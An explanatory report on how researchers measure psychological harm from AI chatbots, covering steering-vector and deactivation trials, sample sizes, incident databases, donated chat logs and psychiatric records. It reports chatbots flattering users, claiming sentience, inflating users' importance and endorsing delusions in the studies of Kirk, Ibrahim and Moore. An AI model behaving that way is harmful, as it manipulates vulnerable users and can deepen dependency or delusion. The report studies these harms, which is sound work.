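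Dropout further weakens the trial. Fang and colleagues analysed only 39% of the 2,539 people they enrolled, and the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare ways of using it but could not test whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal, to train a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations. They could then set the dose with a multiplier,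 λ:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed feelings. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was an ordinary Llama 3.1 model. Steering gave finer control than written instructions, and users could not undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the chatbot as more relationship-seeking as λ rose. The median commercial model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at about λ = 0.28.

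For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person one of five doses, a topic (their emotional lives or government policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Each person talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive λ with those whose chatbot had a negative one.

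| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Mood around conversations (percentage points) | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health after a month (SD) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month (SD) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and their benefit to mood also declined. Users' attachment did not decline, however. They reported 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and the gap grew over the month. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5), perhaps because people found the warmest version off-putting.

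Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But the pattern is based on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, and it doesn't show that the chatbot had displaced anything in their life. In a behavioural test at the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but those with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so.

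The result for emotional health is informative because its narrow interval makes an effect much larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. A shift of that size could affect millions of people. However, the result compares a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it would show no difference if both made people slightly worse by the same amount.

Kirk and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered the same questions a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month ended up with slightly better emotional health than this single-conversation group, while those who had discussed their feelings did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start. They did randomise the conversation topics, and a month of emotional conversations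 left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than a month of political ones. They suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

The dose also changed the model's sycophancy, not only its warmth. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so flattery could explain some of the effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on sycophancy with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When given a choice, most people preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood. Satisfaction with friends may fall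 before loneliness rises, but a three-week study can't show whether it does.

### Comparing chatbots with other activities

Other researchers have compared using a chatbot with another activity. In short experiments, one session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Adam Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), an article on an app company's website. The relief may not build up over repeated sessions.

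In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot designed to be very supportive, or writing a sentence about their day. Only texting another student significantly reduced loneliness. The writing group helped the researchers separate the chatbot's effect from that of settling in, since students may become less lonely in their first term anyway.

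With about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot did not change loneliness, social health or relationships on average, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

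These trials introduce a chatbot to people who may not want one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead blocked access to AI for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. Neither emotional state nor broader wellbeing changed significantly.

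Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result can't be explained simply by companion chatbots replacing friends. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. If chatbots make people lonelier by replacing conversations like these, they could do so even when their replies contain nothing emotional, and a detector that searches those replies for hazards would miss the harm.

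Other explanations are possible. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The group that gave it up could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the other group. Two weeks after the trial, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, although their logged ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly. Perhaps people had kept up their new social habits, or something other than the absence of AI caused part of the effect.

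### Therapy chatbots

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built to treat mental health problems. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of 210 people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or other disorders, in which Heinz and colleagues gave some participants such a chatbot and kept the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 had fallen by about 6 points among depressed people who used the chatbot and by just under 3 points among those who waited.

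That is a large difference, but we can infer little from it about ordinary use of ChatGPT. The participants had symptoms that could improve, the chatbot followed established treatment methods, and researchers supervised its messages. These conditions don't hold when someone talks to a general chatbot about a failing marriage. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they have not yet received help.

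Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. On average, chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero (0.004 to 0.59). The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. The trials are therefore consistent with a new chatbot helping a great deal or doing serious harm.

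The range is so wide partly because the trials have little in common. In one, ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to 55 patients in their sixties and seventies. Another used a chatbot in an English-speaking course for 99 students, and a third compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for 124 parents in Hong Kong. Chatbots designed mainly for social interaction had larger benefits than those designed for specific tasks, but 14 trials are too few to determine why.

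A fair comparison of therapy chatbots with general ones needs both in the same trial. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The pilot study had only about 60 people in each group.

Benefits to patients can also be small when averaged over a whole population. If a therapy chatbot improves mood by 0.5 standard deviations in 1% of users, the average across all users rises by only 0.005. A harm of 0.01 standard deviations to everyone else would outweigh that benefit on average, although the people who recovered from depression might reasonably think their gain mattered more. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review that treats therapy and companion chatbots separately, concludes that researchers have documented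 harms such as displaced relationships in some groups, but haven't measured their effect on a population.

### How many people a trial needs

None of the chatbot trials was designed to find an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300, because an effect one sixth as large needs 36 times as many people. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit about 7,900 per group.

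Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference each trial had an 80% chance of detecting from a single set of final scores, as the next table shows.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | 62 | 0.50 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 92 | 0.41 |
| Li and colleagues | About 100 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 312 | 0.22 |
| Fang and colleagues, text against one voice | 327 | 0.22 |
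| Kirk and colleagues, warm against cold | About 730 | 0.15 |

Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 3,200 people per group instead of 6,300. This adjustment is probably the main reason Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health is about half as wide as a simple comparison would give.

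Experiments need more people when some participants ignore their instructions. If only half of a group uses the chatbot as assigned, an effect of 0.05 on users becomes an average of 0.025 across the group, which takes about 25,000 people per group to detect. Analysing only the half who complied would need fewer people, but the comparison would no longer be randomised, because participants choose whether to comply.

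Small trials can also exaggerate real effects. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 but estimated one of 0.10, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial this precise would find a significant result only about one time in five, and those results would overestimate the effect, putting it at about 0.09 or more. The direction of their result is therefore more credible than its size.

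Research on social media shows that trials of the necessary size are possible. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks or for only the first week. The trials had about 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). The six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. According to Business Today (2026), the researchers equate the effect with about 3.8% more people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

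Even with that many people, the Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (Reason, 2025). If chatbots affect mood about as much as social media does, most existing trials would probably have missed the effect. A finding of "no significant effect" in a trial of 200 people provides almost no evidence about diffuse harm.

### Missing people and hidden effects

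A large sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when people who drop out differ from those who stay. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey. Suppose loneliness had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more among people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed. Their absence would make that group look about 0.10 standard deviations lonelier than it was, enough to account for the whole estimated effect. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for differences between people who stayed and people who left, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. Kirk and colleagues' trial is less vulnerable to this bias because 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session and dropout was similar in every group.

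Some people never enter a trial. Zhao and colleagues required participants to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who felt unable to do without it would probably have declined. Researchers also often exclude people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, sensibly, for their safety. An average result that shows little harm may therefore not apply to the users most likely to be harmed.

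Four weeks may also be too short to show harm to friendships. A man who turns down one invitation so he can stay in with a chatbot has not damaged the friendship, but he may have after turning down twenty. But a short trial can overstate effects too, because novelty may inflate them at first, as it seems to have done for mood in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Even in a perfect trial, opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a chatbot improves the wellbeing of half its users by 0.2 standard deviations and worsens that of the other half by the same amount. The average would stay the same, and the only change would be that scores became about 2% more spread out. Detecting this change would take about 20,000 people per trial group. If researchers knew beforehand who was in each half, for example because one half lived alone, about 400 people per trial group would be enough to detect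 the difference in effect between the halves.

Researchers should therefore ask participants, before the trial starts, about characteristics that might change the effect. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not more among those who used it for more time each day. A researcher who compares enough subgroups after a trial will find a difference by chance, so a new trial should test this result before anyone relies on it.

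### Natural experiments from product changes

Chatbot companies constantly change their products, and some of these changes resemble experiments. A staggered release is one example. Suppose that a company gives its chatbot a long-term memory in Canada in March and in Australia in September. Between March and June, average loneliness among users rises from 40.0 to 41.0 on a 100-point scale in Canada and from 43.0 to 43.7 in Australia. The estimated effect of memory is the difference between the two changes:

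(41.0 − 40.0) − (43.7 − 43.0) = 0.3 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for Australians being lonelier to begin with. It assumes that loneliness would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, which is questionable when one is heading into summer and the other into winter. Researchers can check whether loneliness rose and fell together in the two countries in earlier years, or compare many regions with different release dates.

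Withholding a feature from randomly chosen users is better because it is a genuine experiment. Companies already test new features this way, but they usually measure clicks or time spent. To measure wellbeing, a company would have to send both groups a questionnaire. If 2% of users replied, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would require inviting about 314,000 people per group, a small fraction of a billion users. The results could still be biased if the feature affected who replied. A company would find it easier to justify delaying an entertaining new voice than withholding better responses to suicidal users.

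Sudden changes to a model are also useful, because users don't choose them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic and withdrew it within days. Researchers with weekly wellbeing data could have looked for a jump at the update and a fall after the withdrawal, and checked whether users of other chatbots showed the same pattern. But a few days is too short to change friendships, so they could have detected at most a brief effect on mood.

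Replika's removal of erotic role-play had a stronger effect on users. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. Users had not chosen the change or its date, so the surge of grief is unlikely to have been a coincidence.

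The study gives good evidence that some users had formed bonds strong enough that losing them hurt. It doesn't show how many, because people who post about an app are not typical of its users and angry posts encourage others. It also doesn't show whether the companion had been good or bad for them, because they could grieve in either case. To find out, researchers would need to know how users were doing before they started using the app and whether they were better or worse off a year after the change.

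### Comparison with workplace trials

Occupational researchers can't easily change one worker's conditions alone, because a change such as a new rota applies to the whole team. They therefore run cluster trials, which assign entire teams at random. Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues published one in 2016 with 867 workers at an American IT company. Some work groups received a programme that gave staff more control over their hours and trained supervisors to support employees' personal lives.

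Over 12 months, the programme reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress among employees who first answered the survey before the company announced a merger, but had few effects on those who first answered afterwards. An outside event can therefore alter the result of even a well-designed trial, and a major model update could do the same to a chatbot trial.

Cluster trials need more people because colleagues resemble one another. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each team and *r* is the share of variation that lies between teams. With teams of 20 and an *r* of 2%, which Swedish researchers found for self-rated health, the factor is 1.38. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 8,700 people, or 433 teams, in each group. Few employers have that many teams, so workplace trials usually have to look for larger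 effects.

Researchers can usually assign individuals to use or give up a chatbot, which costs less than assigning groups, but they may miss effects that pass between people. One person who gives up ChatGPT can ask a friend for a recipe instead, but the friend may still ask ChatGPT. If everyone in a school gave it up, pupils would have more reason to ask each other for help. The effect on loneliness could be several times larger than in a trial of scattered individuals, or it could be smaller if busy classmates grew tired of the questions. Measuring the difference would require a trial that assigned whole schools or other groups of friends.

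## Counting cases in incident reports and health records

Regulators and employers have traditionally judged safety by lagging indicators such as injury records and compensation claims, which miss most psychological harm at work. A worker with depression appears in the compensation figures only if they see a doctor, blame their job, file a claim and have an insurer accept it. If half the remaining cases dropped out at each step, about 6% would be left. The process is also slow, so this year's claims may reflect a rota the employer has since replaced.

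### Injury rates

American companies usually report a total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one case a year per 100 workers. A work-related injury or illness is recordable if it needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The rate counts all recordable cases equally, so a cut that needs four stitches adds as much to it as a death.

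*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates how precise these rates are. It assumes that injuries occur at random with a constant underlying risk, then works out which true rates are consistent with a given count.

| Cases | Hours worked | Reported rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
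| 2 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 0.55 to 7.29 |
| 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, though a client might well prefer a contractor with a rate of 0.8 to one with a rate of 1.4. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

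The researchers also tested whether past rates predicted future ones, using monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96% to 98% of the variation was random and that useful predictions needed at least 100 months of data. The rates had no detectable association with deaths. The companies may still have differed in safety, but the counts were too small to show it.

Under-reporting makes the rate biased as well as noisy. Exponent (2023), a consultancy, lists it among the rate's flaws, along with "case management", which can mean steering an injured worker towards treatment that counts as first aid. A company that punishes people for reporting injuries can therefore have a better rate than one that encourages reporting.

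Small teams can learn almost nothing from their own record. The 24 call handlers in the earlier example work about 48,000 hours a year, so at a true rate of 1 they would have a recordable case about once every four years and a 79% chance of having none in a given year. A new rota that halved the risk would raise that chance to 89%, so their manager could not tell from the record whether it had worked.

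### Press and court cases

Researchers have plenty of use to study when a chatbot has a billion users, but cases of psychological harm become known mainly when a journalist, lawyer or researcher takes an interest. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, screened the first 100 Google News results for each of several searches. They kept 71 articles in English or French, which described 36 cases.

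Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of all 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

These figures describe news coverage, not users. Several articles can cover the same death. The searches included phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", which partly determined which products and outcomes the researchers found, and none included the word "loneliness". The researchers looked for articles from November 2022 onwards, but all the articles they kept were from September 2025 to January 2026, when there were many lawsuits to report.

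A court case requires someone who can find a lawyer and identify a company to sue. Even simple tallies of lawsuits disagree. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI by the end of 2025, involving ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) had already counted 13 product-liability suits by 7 November.

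The number of lawsuits can also differ greatly from the number of people harmed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company faced 13 new complaints in two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general and shared lawyers and large passages of text, one was a proposed class action about children's data, and only four concerned harm to particular individuals. A month earlier, The Guardian (2026) had reported 30 suits against the company over a single mass shooting in Canada.

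### Incident databases and user posts

Incident databases collect reports like these. The largest, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses language models to catalogue news stories and has over 17,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, has over 1,600. Both cover all kinds of AI harm, so psychological harm from chatbots accounts for only part of each total.

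One incident can involve any number of people. OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025) counts lawsuits by several families as one incident, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) counts an entire Danish study of psychiatric records as one. The second entry also states that chatbots directly caused worsening illness and even suicides, although the Danish researchers stressed that they had no evidence of causation.

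Social media posts include experiences that newspapers would never report. Rowe and colleagues used a model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that described harms or fears related to AI. Some described grief after a company discontinued an AI companion, a theme that grew over the period.

The model's reported recall of 0.97 comes from a check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts. The results imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts were about AI harm. But in the full collection, unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of those unflagged posts was also about AI harm, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was about 0.80. Because there was only one missed post in the check, the true recall could be between about 0.40 and 0.99.

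The choice of forum matters even more. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one for discussing the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Addiction and dependency was the main theme of about 15% of the posts in their thematic breakdown. That percentage doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, because people joined these forums to discuss such problems.

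### Donated conversations

Chat logs give much more detail than a post or a news story. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs containing 391,562 messages, provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or by their families. Some were recruited through a public survey or journalists, and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation.

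The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a model to look for each one. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It also found that 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or suggested that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

In a check of 560 labels, the model's labels matched those of most human annotators 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to just over half of those 69.

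The study has no comparison group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so they can't tell whether people who stay well receive as much flattery from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient, but perhaps people who were already absorbed in a conversation were more likely to prompt such claims. The researchers say that their list of behaviours describes these 19 people and can't be used to identify delusional conversations.

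### Psychiatric records

Health records cover a known number of patients, unlike press reports and donated logs. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, searched the notes of a Danish region's psychiatric services for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. Two of the researchers read the 181 matching notes, from 126 patients, and judged that 38 patients might have come to harm. These included 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders.

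*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in the search | 53,974 | 215,712 |
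| Possible harm of any kind | 38 (0.070%) | Not counted |
| Delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The two results for delusions or psychosis are fairly close, but neither measures the risk to patients who use chatbots. The denominators include patients who had never used one, which makes the risk look too low. The numerators include only patients whose clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. If clinicians recorded one case in ten, the Danish total would be 380 patients, or 0.7%. The Danish search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Replika.

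Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The comparison is misleading because their figure covers hospital patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers ordinary users over one week.

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with only three of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable when psychosis begins. But clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about daily life than they ask patients they have treated for years.

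Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes increased over time, which could reflect more harm, more use or more curiosity among staff. Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are "risky if you have a severe mental illness". That is sensible advice from a clinician while the evidence is incomplete, but the records can't confirm it. They also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness. Staff may be less likely to record a habit that causes no trouble, so comparing these 32 patients with the 38 cases of possible harm can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

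### The base-rate problem

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, the number of deaths would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

These deaths would occur even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. They amount to about 2,100 a week among its weekly users, so a death within days of a conversation is not in itself evidence that the conversation contributed. The true number may be higher or lower because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and nationality.

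If ChatGPT increased its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 more deaths a year, 30 times the number of cases in Chung and colleagues' review. Chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, since a count of 108,000 independent deaths has a standard deviation of only about 330. But nobody could identify the chatbot's effect from the annual total, because suicide rates also vary from year to year with unemployment, alcohol use and access to treatment. A rise from 9.0 to 9.1 per 100,000 would add 1,200 deaths, and a 1% increase in the number of users would add 1,080.

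Comparing users with non-users would be difficult too. Even with two groups of equal size, researchers would need data on about 317,000 suicides, more than 40% of the world's annual total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in risk. Slight differences in age or health between the groups could easily produce a difference that small.

Benefits would be just as hard to see. If ChatGPT prevented 1% of these deaths, about 1,080 more people would survive each year, but few of them would appear in a newspaper and none in a lawsuit. A product could save more people than it killed and still regularly produce terrible cases. For the same reason, a short list of known cases does not prove that a product is safe.

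### What cases can reveal

Case evidence is much better at showing how harm happens than how common it is. Some people in Moore and colleagues' study devised rituals to preserve "their" chatbot's memory between conversations, and feared that its developer would erase it. Another started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Few people would have thought to test for that shift beforehand, but a researcher who had read the log could design a test for it.

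*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose first episode of psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents noticed that he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A single case can't show that the chatbot was responsible, but other psychiatrists might now ask about chatbots when a patient isn't responding to treatment.

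Researchers are also most likely to discover severe but rare harm through individual cases. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have only a 2% chance of including such a person. Among 1.2 billion users, 12,000 would be seriously harmed.

A log in which a chatbot endorses a delusion and suggests an action in response, and the user reports taking it, is much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to harm than a death soon after a conversation. Even then, the chatbot may be only part of the explanation. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

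### Lessons from drug side effects

Medicine has a similar problem with side effects too rare to appear in trials. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions to a regulator without having to prove that the drug caused them. The regulator looks for unusual patterns and commissions proper studies of the most worrying ones.

One common method needs no information about how many people take the drug. Suppose that a chatbot register contained 1,000 reports about one product, 60 of them involving delusions, and 4,000 reports about all the others, 80 of them involving delusions. The calculation would be:

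(60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (80 ÷ 4,000) = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the reports about the first product, which is a good reason to investigate it, but the ratio doesn't measure risk. A newspaper story about delusions could have prompted that product's users to report them. A chatbot that doubled every kind of harm would have a ratio of 1, because each kind's share of the reports would stay the same.

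Side-effect reporting works best for outcomes that are otherwise rare. Doctors were able to identify thalidomide as a cause of limb defects in babies in 1961 because such defects were so unusual. A chatbot register would be more useful for strange new delusions than for loneliness, which has many other causes and which few people would think to report.

### A case definition and a register

According to a review in Psychiatric Times (October 2025), there was no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Anyone setting up such monitoring would first have to define a case. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that the popular label "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

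The definition of a case can change the count considerably. Chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis in 28 patients at Vanderbilt. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, so including them would have doubled the total.

A standard definition of a case could require a diagnosis, evidence that the person used a chatbot before getting worse, and a check for other causes such as drugs or lack of sleep. Reviewers could then grade the chatbot's role as possible, probable or well established. As in drug safety, they could ask whether the problem eased after the person stopped using the chatbot, and whether it returned after they started again.

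A register would apply that definition to everyone and give each person one entry, however many lawsuits or articles they appeared in. It would need to record the chatbot version and the dates of use, because a company can change its product overnight, unlike a drug manufacturer. Companies would also have to supply the number of users of each version by age and country, so researchers could turn counts into rates. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases, since these might reveal early warning signs.

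Clinicians could provide the missing comparison group by asking all their patients about chatbots, not only those with unusual beliefs. Suppose 40% of people in a first episode of psychosis had been using a chatbot for hours a day, compared with 30% of other patients of the same age. The odds ratio would be about 1.6. Psychosis might still have led to the heavy use, but researchers could check chat logs, with the patients' permission, to see whether the long conversations or the strange beliefs came first.

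## Leading indicators and how to test them

Even a perfect register of cases would record harm only after it had happened. Leading indicators are meant to give earlier warning. Occupational researchers have been testing one candidate, Psychosocial Safety Climate (PSC), since 2010. PSC is a score for how seriously workers think senior managers take their psychological health.

### Psychosocial Safety Climate

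PSC comes one causal step before the hazards that HSE's tool measures. If a call centre's directors care only about the number of calls, they may buy software that allows no pause between them, and the handlers then lose control of their pace. A low PSC score should reveal the directors' attitude before the software is installed. *Benchmarks for Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Berthelsen, Muhonen and colleagues, 2020) repeats a common description of PSC as the "cause of the causes" of work stress.

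The standard questionnaire has 12 items, three in each of four domains. *Reliability and Validity of the Japanese Version* (Inoue, Eguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from each domain.

| Domain | Typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | Senior managers quickly fix problems that affect our psychological health |
| Management priority | Staff wellbeing is a priority here |
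| Organisational communication | I hear about psychological safety issues that affect me |
| Organisational participation | Managers consult employees and unions about psychological health |

Workers rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the total runs from 12 to 60. *Contextualising the Effectiveness of an Employee Assistance Program Intervention on Psychological Health* (Bouzikos, Afsharian and colleagues, 2022) lists four bands for the risk of depression.

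| Score | Risk |
|---|---|
| 41 to 60 | Low |
| 38 to 40 | Medium |
| 27 to 37 | High |
| 12 to 26 | Very high |

A worker who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement would score 36, so a department can be in the high-risk band without anyone complaining about its managers.

The bands depend on what researchers compare the scores with. A 2015 study by Bailey, Dollard and Richards, cited in UniSA's *Psychosocial Saftey Climate and its importance in Higher Degree Research* (2024), based the threshold of 41 on job strain and depressive symptoms. Berthelsen and colleagues set Swedish thresholds for a four-item version by asking workers whether their employer followed good safety practices. An average answer of 2.5 per item counts as "fair" practice on the Swedish thresholds but as high risk on the Australian bands.

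One person's score is also fairly unstable. When 1,400 Japanese workers answered again after two weeks, Inoue and colleagues found agreement of only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Few managers change that much in two weeks, so a team's average is safer to use than one person's score.

### Four tests

Anyone who wants to use an indicator to prevent harm should put it through four tests:

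1. **Timing:** it changes before the harm occurs.
2. **Prediction:** it forecasts harm in data that researchers didn't use to design it.
3. **Intervention:** when someone changes the hazard, the indicator moves and later harm moves with it.
4. **Incentives:** it keeps its meaning once people are rewarded for improving it.

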